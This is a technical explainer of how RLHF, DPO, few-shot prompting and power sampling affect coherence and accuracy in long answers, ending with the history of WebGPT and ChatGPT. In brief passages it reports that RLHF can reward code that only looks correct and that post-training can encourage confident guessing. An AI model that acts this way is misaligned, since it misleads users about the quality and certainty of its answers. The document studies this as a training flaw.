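Pretraining does teach some consistency over long distances, since using each connection between distant passages lowers the loss a little and the model reads an enormous amount of text. Comparisons put more weight on consistency, but each one carries very little information. Schulman described this problem on Talk RL when discussing WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that answered questions by searching the web. A labeler might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and the training used only "one bit of information" from that work. OpenAI also had labelers rate coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities separately, but using those ratings hardly improved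 the results. Schulman found this frustrating and thought better results should be possible.

### From one score to every token

The reward model scores the complete answer, but the training algorithm has to adjust the probability of each token. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that a score at the end is a weak signal because it does not show which parts of the answer were good or bad.

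PPO gets around this with the value function's estimates of the final score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the value function is another large language model that learns alongside the policy. If the estimate rises after a token, the token probably helped, and if it falls, the token probably hurt. Leaving the KL penalty aside, let V be the estimate, with the actual score taking its place at the end of the answer. The change at step t is

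δ(t) = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

The algorithm combines this with later changes to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a choice turned out than expected:

advantage(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit or blame a token gets for what happens after it. PPO then adjusts the model's weights to increase the sum of advantage × log p(token), while limiting the size of each change. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

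For the guide with the contradiction, we can keep the numbers manageable by treating each paragraph as one step. The value function might predict a score of 0.5 at the start, while the finished guide scores −0.3.

| Paragraph | Estimate before | Estimate after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.26 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −0.08 | −1.1 |
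| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.55 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.3 (actual score) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With λ at 0, only the fourth paragraph is penalized, which is correct here but depends entirely on good estimates. Setting λ to 1 penalizes the three sound paragraphs too. That error averages out over many answers, because sound paragraphs also appear in guides that score well, but it makes each update noisy. According to course notes from Stable Lab, the noise is worse in long answers, where the effect of one token is hard to separate from the effects of everything that follows, and a λ below 1 reduces it.

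A reward for the whole answer can reduce contradictions in long text only if the reward model has learned to give contradictory answers lower scores. It can learn this only if labelers notice the contradictions, and a labeler who reads quickly may have forgotten the first paragraph by the fourth.

### Practice on the model's own drafts

RLHF may also reduce exposure bias, because the model trains on text it generated, and a mistake that leads to more mistakes lowers the reward for the whole answer.

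The classic argument for this kind of practice comes from imitation learning, in which a system such as a self-driving car learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound because the learner's own actions determine the situations it meets next. A car that drifts toward the edge of the road sees views that a good driver's recordings rarely include. Suppose the learner makes a wrong choice at a rate of ε in situations the expert would reach. A University of Washington lecture gives a simplified form of the bound for a task of T steps:

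learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T² × ε

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps after it. If ε is 0.1% and the learner never recovers, doubling the length of a task from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the average number of steps spent in error, from 4.9 to 18.8.

Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction instead. In later versions of this approach, the learner acts, and the expert shows what to do in each situation the learner reaches. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of performance. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the bound on this gap for interactive training is also quadratic.

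Like interactive training, RLHF uses the learner's own behavior. But the model gets only a score from a reward model, with no expert to supply the right next token, so the better bound for interactive training does not automatically apply to RLHF.

Copying may also be less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed copying with the logarithmic loss, the one language models use. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, they proved that the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most roughly

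R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the range of the total reward and n is the number of examples. The length of the task does not appear. If an answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, R is 1 however long the answer is.

The proof bounds the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert's path, instead of counting errors step by step. If two drivers each respond to a given situation the same way every time, they will first disagree at the same point whichever one is driving. The chance that the learner ever disagrees with the expert is therefore the same on the expert's recorded drives as on the learner's own, and the logarithmic loss keeps that chance low.

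People write the same thing in many ways, so they are experts whose choices vary. For such experts, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall shrinks more slowly as examples accumulate, though it still does not depend on length when the range of the total reward is fixed. When every step can earn its own reward, the number of examples needed can grow with the square of the length. Interactive training does not solve this in every case.

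The result also requires a learner that can represent the expert's behavior exactly and that uses the same weights at every step. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, do share weights across steps, but no model can exactly reproduce everything people write. In the team's experiments, the learner had the same design as the expert. Longer tasks did not noticeably hurt the performance of a simulated walking robot or a player of the Atari game BeamRider. Performance did get worse with length in a small language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to the expert's behavior becoming more complex as the sequences grew.

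Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues then studied learners that cannot match their examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that these learners' errors can grow with length. If the best available model is at a squared distance of ε² from the target, next-token training may settle on a model whose squared distance is about ε² times the length, up to a ceiling. The same barrier applies to any training that adds up separate losses for each token, including interactive training with an expert.

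Training the model on its own drafts would therefore not be enough if a teacher graded it one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that a method that compares whole sequences can avoid the growth in error, though it takes too much computation to be practical. They did not analyze RLHF, so their result gives some theoretical support for judging the whole answer but does not prove that using a reward model's score avoids the growth in error.

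### Recognizing a good answer and writing one

Because people can judge answers more easily than they can write them, RLHF can take a model beyond the quality of its demonstrations. A similar argument applies to the networks themselves, since a reward model may need fewer comparisons to learn what a good answer looks like than a policy needs to learn how to produce one.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a language model on its own answers with a reward model usually works better in practice than direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against the starting model. A reward model learns from the same comparisons, so its scores cannot contain any information about people's preferences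 that the comparisons lack. The paper proves that the two approaches reach the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model and policy that can represent the same set of scoring rules.

They reproduced this gap using OpenAI's Reddit summarization data and Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. One group of models learned directly from the human comparisons. For the other, the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the summarization model write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new comparison. Both groups used DPO with the same settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on their own summaries won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often. A model that had already learned from the human comparisons also improved after a round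 of training on its own summaries, without any new human labels.

The team tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the optimization easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results.
- Reward models might be better at using varied data. But the gain remained when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- Training on its own text might keep a model closer to its starting point. But both groups had the same kind of penalty for moving away.
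- Reward models might generalize better to new answers. They did, but this leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

Their explanation is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The reward model finds a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by such rules. Two results support the premise that judging is simpler. Reward models that scored the summary as a whole predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those that had to express their score as a sum of token log probabilities, as a language model does. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones. InstructGPT's largest policy also learned from a much smaller reward model.

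The explanation also predicts that the gain will disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, training on the model's own output improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. The gain vanished when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by that standard requires the reference summary, and a model that had it could simply output it.

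The two-word test is ambiguous because errors also cannot compound in a summary that short. The ROUGE-L test is better evidence that something other than length was responsible, because it did not shorten the summaries. But it may show only that a reward model does not help when it cannot predict the score.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models benefit from learning to recover from mistakes, since a model cannot delete a bad token. It can write a correction, but RLHF might help mainly by preventing mistakes. Their experiments do not settle the question for GPT-4, because the summaries were at most 53 tokens long and the comparison was between two ways of using preferences, not between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on problems that require longer planning, but did not test this.

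### Concentrating probability on good answers

Next-token training penalizes a model for giving low probability to any text in its training data, good or bad. RLHF lets the model stop producing bad text. The ideal policy, p_best, gives each answer the starting model's probability times exp(reward / β), divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no policy does better, rewrite the training objective in terms of p_best:

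expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model) = β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ p_best)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals p_best.

Suppose that when a base model is asked for a long essay, 10% of its answers are coherent, 60% start well but drift, and 30% do something else entirely.

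| Answer | Reward | Before RLHF | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 2 | 10% | 51% | 89% |
| Drifting | 0 | 60% | 41% | 10% |
| Off-task | −1 | 30% | 8% | 1% |

With β at 1, training multiplies the old probability of the coherent answer by e², or about 7.4, and that of the off-task answer by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Dividing each result by the total gives the percentages in the table. A user who asks once now usually gets a coherent essay, even though the model has learned no new way to write.

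The result depends heavily on the base model. If only 0.1% of its essays were coherent and 69.9% drifted, the ideal policy with β at 0.5 would write a coherent one only 7% of the time. An answer with zero probability under the base model would stay at zero. So it matters that people got good long text from GPT-4's base model by picking the best of several continuations.

The formula for p_best also shows how a reward at the end should change the choice of a single token. A token's new probability is its old one multiplied by the average of exp(reward / β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer from there, then rescaled. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two opening sentences, but 20% of its essays are coherent after the first and 60% after the second, while the rest drift. If coherent essays score 2 points higher than drifting ones and β is 1, the ideal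 policy chooses the second opening 68% of the time. The trained model's choice of opening therefore depends on how the essay is likely to turn out, as well as on how often people write that opening.

On Talk RL, Schulman described a pretrained model as an ensemble of all the people who wrote on the internet. He said fine-tuning can at least narrow its range to something like the best writer or style in the training data. What counts as best depends on the instructions to labelers, and he said OpenAI's instructions could lead to a style that is safe and "a bit corporate". This is a description, not a measurement, and he applied it to supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. GPT-4's loss of calibration is consistent with it.

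Goldberg considered another possible advantage of rewards. Supervised training penalizes a model for departing from the exact wording of an example, even if its own wording is equally good, whereas either wording can earn a high reward. Goldberg was not convinced that this was the main reason for RLHF, because supervised training works well in practice despite the problem.

### Learning when to say "I don't know"

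Schulman gave a further argument in an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts learned in pretraining, and said fine-tuning teaches the model how to use them. Suppose a training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". A model that already knows the title learns to answer from what it knows, but a model that doesn't learns to produce a plausible title even when it doesn't know the right one. Conversely, training a model to decline questions it could answer teaches it to withhold information.

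Labelers cannot prevent this by writing only correct answers, because they do not know what the model knows. Examples can teach it to say that it is unsure, but not when to say so. With reinforcement learning, the model tries to answer and the score depends on the result. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

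p − c × (1 − p)

from answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c at 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c at 3 it is 75%. Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they knew the answer, at least to simple questions, so rewards could teach them where to draw the line.

In a long answer, one invented fact can lead to more. Schulman said that one cause of hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, is that the model continues an earlier mistake.

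Readers of Goldberg's essay, which restated and extended the argument, raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning changes the whole network, so a model might learn the missing fact. Goldberg had allowed for this. Memorizing one answer does no harm, but developers want the model to generalize, and such examples teach it to make things up. The other objection was that InstructGPT's SFT models invented facts less often than those trained with PPO. That is a fair objection to any claim that RLHF always reduces hallucination, but the measurement came from tasks where the prompt supplied the facts. TruthfulQA is closer to Schulman's case because it tests what a model knows, and InstructGPT did much better on it than the SFT models.

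Whether RLHF teaches a model to hedge depends on how people score the answers. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", c is 0 and the model should always guess. Vempala argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI researchers, that post-training often has this flaw and so encourages confident guessing. According to slides from a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, reinforcement learning reliably improved factual accuracy when an automated method ranked answers by how factual they were, "unlike typical RLHF".

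Schulman acknowledged similar problems. A comparison shows which answer a labeler preferred, but not how much better or more accurate it was, so the reward model learns little about how heavily to penalize an error. Long answers also tend to mix true and false statements. He gave the example of a single error in 100 lines of code, which a labeler could easily miss. If the labeler did miss it, RLHF would reward the code for looking right.

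## Tests of other explanations: few examples, better sampling and longer answers

If GPT-4's base model could already write good long answers some of the time, methods other than a preference reward might also have made it do so reliably. Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 to test this, but they have tried other methods on smaller models with public weights, and one team also tested prompting on GPT-4's base model.

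### A thousand good examples

The simplest alternative explanation is that training on a small set of good answers is enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons. Three quarters of the examples came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a fiction forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, while the demonstrations for InstructGPT had averaged fewer than 100.

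Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts, including text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and GPT-4. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. From this, Zhou and colleagues argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

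The models in these comparisons were built on different base models, so the results cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining. Other results from the project bear more directly on the hypothesis. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, but filtering the examples for quality did. The researchers also found that LIMA's answers kept improving while its predictions of held-out text got worse, so they chose the final version by hand. Next-token loss was a poor guide to the quality of whole answers even when all the training examples were good.

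LIMA was less reliable than commercial models. Zhou and colleagues warned that an unlucky sample could often produce a weak response, which resembles Schulman's complaint about the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. In 6 of 10 live conversations, LIMA stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Schulman told Patel about a similar case at OpenAI. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email. Roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things largely fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples did not mention.

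Later work narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes experiments with up to 10,000 examples, scored on standardized tests because ratings of chat are subjective. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that critics have found many tasks need a significant amount of fine-tuning before performance levels off. It offers a more exact version of the hypothesis, based on the length of the program someone must add to a model to get strong performance from it. In tests on two small open models, post-training made these programs much shorter, though the pretrained models could already reach the same performance with longer programs. Post-training can therefore make a model far easier to use without adding much ability.

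### Examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had the 7-billion-parameter RLHF version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the lower-ranked tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The two models' predictions also grew more alike as the answer went on.

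These figures make the two models look more alike than they are in use. A disagreement rate of 22.3% is about 134 tokens in a 600-token answer. The base model was also continuing the tuned model's text at every position, rather than its own. The test shows that the base model can continue a good answer, but not that its answer would still be good after it had written the first 300 tokens itself, which is when exposure bias would matter.

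Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models without any fine-tuning. Their prompt, called URIAL, puts general instructions and three sample answers before the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the RLHF version's 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 base model with URIAL scored a little below its RLHF version. The answers were short, averaging 171 words for the larger model with URIAL.

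In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got access to GPT-4's base model and gave it the same prompt. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that a GPT-4 judge scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer | Follow-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 7.37 | 7.03 |
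| GPT-4, base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 release | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The MT-Bench results are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 on open-ended requests, although the benchmark does not measure coherence over long answers. With three examples in its prompt, the base model scored within a point of the released model on first answers but 4 points lower on follow-ups. Part of that gap may come from the prompt, whose examples all show single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but they did not try this on GPT-4.

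They also found that fine-tuning on single exchanges led to much better follow-up answers than putting such examples in the prompt. That fits Brockman's memory of an early GPT-4 that could answer a second question even though it had been trained only on single requests.

Much of URIAL's success came from always choosing the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and about 7.0 with them. The base version's scores depended heavily on the settings, especially the amount of randomness, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well with all of them. Fine-tuning had apparently made unsuitable tokens so unlikely that random sampling seldom picked them.

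### Sampling whole answers

If good answers are already likely, a better way of drawing them might replace training altogether. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew answers in proportion to a power of their probability:

p_power(answer) = p(answer)^α / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. They set α to 4, so an answer that the base model finds twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to come out.

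Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose an answer can start with opening A, which has a 40% chance and only one possible continuation, or opening B, which has a 60% chance and three continuations, each with a 20% chance overall. With α at 2, power sampling squares the probability of each whole answer. A then has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B has 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A comes out 57% of the time. The corresponding low temperature squares the probabilities of the openings instead, giving 0.4² for A and 0.6² for B, so A comes out only 31% of the time. Power sampling takes into account the full answers that can follow each opening, as a reward for the whole answer does.

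The ideal RLHF policy weights the original model's probability p by exp(reward / β). If the reward is log p, this gives p raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Power sampling with α = 4 therefore samples from the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1/3 and the model's own log probability as the reward, which uses no human judgment.

Computing Z would mean summing a term for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution by trial and error. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new draft based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each one. After up to 10 attempts, it moves on to the next block.

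They compared this with GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each answer against others to the same prompt instead of using a value function. GRPO trained the model on math problems with automatically checked answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, the results were:

| Method | Competition math (MATH500) | Python functions (HumanEval) | Win rate on general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
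| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 7.05% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 5.29% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 8.59% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 74.0% | 56.1% | 7.62% |

Power sampling used no new data and left the weights unchanged, so all its answers came from the base model. When it nearly matches reinforcement learning on math, this suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the gain from training as a reduction in computation, because sharpening makes a near-optimal answer easier to draw. Without training, the search must be repeated for every answer. On MATH500, power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

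Later studies examined which part of the method produces the gains. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling departs from the base model mainly at a few clustered points where the next token is uncertain, and they save computation by resampling there. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned a base model to match the power distribution directly. This approximated the distribution much better than the samplers had, but the gains were noisy and appeared only with certain models and tasks. They concluded that the samplers succeed by finding answers that are already likely under the base model, and that matching the exact distribution matters little.

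The win rates on general requests are weaker evidence about GPT-4, because Karan and Du compared power sampling with a model trained on math, not one trained on human preferences with RLHF. Sharpening also makes common errors more common. If a base model gives a popular misconception 70% of the time and the truth 30%, power sampling with α at 4 gives the misconception 97% of the time. GPT-4 instead made fewer of these errors on TruthfulQA, an improvement that required some outside information about which answers were better.

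### Preferences without reinforcement learning

That information can come from preference comparisons without PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the ideal RLHF policy and solved it for the reward:

reward = β × log(p_best(answer) / p_start(answer)) + β × log Z

Every answer to a given prompt has the same Z, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so Z drops out. The policy can then take the place of the reward model in the loss:

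loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p_start(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_start(rejected))])

where p is the policy's probability and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the other's, the gap in brackets is log 4. With β at 0.5, the policy then implies a 67% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. The policy writes no new answers during DPO.

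On OpenAI's Reddit summarization data, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people preferred its summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These may not be the best results PPO can get, since people still preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time. In later experiments, Swamy and colleagues got better results by also training the model on its own summaries.

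As a control in the same project, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on the summaries that people had preferred, and it hardly improved. The comparisons seem to have helped by showing the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

The preference stage adds less in other data. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams built their own example answers and preference pairs. One team's SFT model beat the base model on 64% of the team's 50 prompts and lost on 2%. Adding DPO changed neither figure, and the SFT and DPO models tied on most prompts. For another team, DPO helped on prompts written by other people, winning 40% to 22%. Preferences probably help most when people can recognize a good answer but cannot list all the acceptable ones. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model, reaches that conclusion and includes open-ended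 writing among its examples.

Schulman has described another route that avoids reinforcement learning. When Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, he said that if GPT-3.5 had been available there, people could have come "pretty close" by editing the model's outputs and training it on them over several rounds, though this would have taken considerable effort. He said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even excellent human text perfectly.

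Schulman added that this process would look "a bit more like RL". Like RLHF, it trains the model on its own text and has people judge the results, but it doesn't use a reward model or PPO. This is an expert's estimate rather than an experimental result, but Schulman helped invent PPO and had little reason to play down its importance.

### How much of the gain was length

People and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, so some of RLHF's measured success may be an increase in length, as it partly was in OpenAI's 2020 summaries. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this on LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data. They sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored everything except length:

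reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Language models standing in for human judges then compared each version with the SFT model.

| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
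| Conversations with synthetic preferences (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward model trained on human comparisons thus did about as well as a reward based only on length. But length cannot fully explain the results, even here. On the WebGPT questions, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to write longer answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate on the conversations fell from 64% to 51%.

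The reward models were also weak. WebGPT's predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, and InstructGPT's about 72% of the time on its own data. A reward model that has learned little else will rely on length. These experiments show that RLHF can produce apparent progress by making answers longer, but they do not measure how much of GPT-4's apparent progress came from length.

Automatic evaluations have the same bias toward longer answers. AlpacaEval, for example, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) adjusted the results for length with a logistic regression, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries, and added a term for the difficulty of the request.

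Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be verbose. After the correction, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's scores and rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction could go too far when an answer is longer because it covers more, but the closer match with human votes suggests that it usually helps.

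The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gave answers about two thirds as long as the baseline's, and the length correction raised its win rate from 22.1% to 35.3%. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open ones trained with RLHF. Length may have played some part in GPT-4's training, but the released model's ranking did not depend on writing more than its rivals.

### Long-form writing since 2025

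Few of these experiments tested answers long enough to become incoherent. Newer studies of long writing have tested such answers, and their results mostly favor rewards for the whole text. *POLARIS* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that supervised fine-tuning on long synthetic examples can make models write more than 10,000 words, but the text is not necessarily coherent. In *ACE-RL* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning averaged 75.68 on tests of long-form generation, while a related model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a collection of long examples, averaged 62.11. The two models also learned from different data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

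Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and let it write up to 14,000 tokens. They averaged three signals: a reward model trained on human preferences about writing, a score for suitable length, and a format check that penalized repetition, which was needed because a model can reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. On 100 writing requests, 40% of which called for more than 2,000 words, the model's Elo rating rose from about 200 to about 700 during training.

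Two other changes mattered as much. A version that planned in writing before it answered reached a rating of about 1,200. Further pretraining on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers, mixed with a small amount of the planning model's own reasoning, raised it to about 1,400. That model started above 1,000 before any reinforcement learning of its own, so what reinforcement learning could achieve depended heavily on the base model.

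Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on such tasks. However, their automatic judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they had built the writing reward model, so the two may have similar biases. The reward model also did not check facts in detail. Other developers combine the methods. *Writing-RL* (2025) starts with supervised fine-tuning on writing examples and continues with PPO, using another model's pairwise comparisons as the reward.

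### Which explanations compete

Small sets of examples, power sampling and RLHF are compatible explanations, since each can work by raising the probability of answers the base model could already give. They differ in what determines which answers become more likely. The base model's own probabilities are often a good enough guide for math problems, but a bad one for familiar falsehoods. A few examples of good style also help little with those falsehoods, so human judgments have the most to add there.

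The explanations differ on how much reinforcement learning itself contributed. DPO and Schulman's remark suggest that OpenAI could have replaced PPO. Feedback on the model's own answers looks harder to replace, because Schulman doubted that a single round of human-written examples would be enough, and LIMA, which was fine-tuned only on such examples, remained unreliable.

High win rates might reflect longer answers rather than better ones, but length cannot explain why long answers would stop deteriorating. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong, so rewarding length alone would have made the problem Tworek described worse.

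For GPT-4, the MT-Bench scores suggest that a good prompt could have achieved much of the quality of single answers without post-training, and that post-training mattered more for continuing a conversation. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from supervised training, RLHF or chat data.

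## The release of ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 and the arrival of GPT-4

OpenAI's interest in chat data grew out of a project on answering questions. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to research a question on the web and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Schulman worked on the project before he led ChatGPT's development. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that WebGPT eventually turned into ChatGPT.

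### WebGPT

WebGPT worked in a text-only browser. At each step it received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page, and responded with one command, such as running a search, clicking a link or saving a quotation. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the quotations it had saved. Labelers could then check the answer's facts against these quotations without doing their own research.

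GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so people first used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Most came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, each between two of the model's answers, and trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of them.

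Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of using the reward model. When they used it to train the 175-billion-parameter model with PPO, labelers preferred that model's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. When they used best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the demonstration model, labelers preferred the picked answers 68% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-n brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggested that the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one, and that selecting among the attempts afterwards had the advantage of hindsight.

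Labelers also preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not beat them, though they acknowledged that it might by making fewer random mistakes. In WebGPT, preferences helped a good deal, but reinforcement learning was a less effective way to use them than selecting among answers.

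WebGPT answered each question only once. Schulman told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat", because people have follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what an ambiguous question means. After the first version, it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational. Murati gave a16z a similar reason, that people in a dialogue can correct each other and express uncertainty.

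### Training the chat model

The team built its chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished pretraining in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman thought of them as mainly for fun uses, such as playing a character. OpenAI's model turned out to be good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but the team came to put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much.

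OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT as InstructGPT, but with different data, according to its launch post of November 30 (OpenAI, 2022). For the supervised stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers hold conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It used the reward model to train the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

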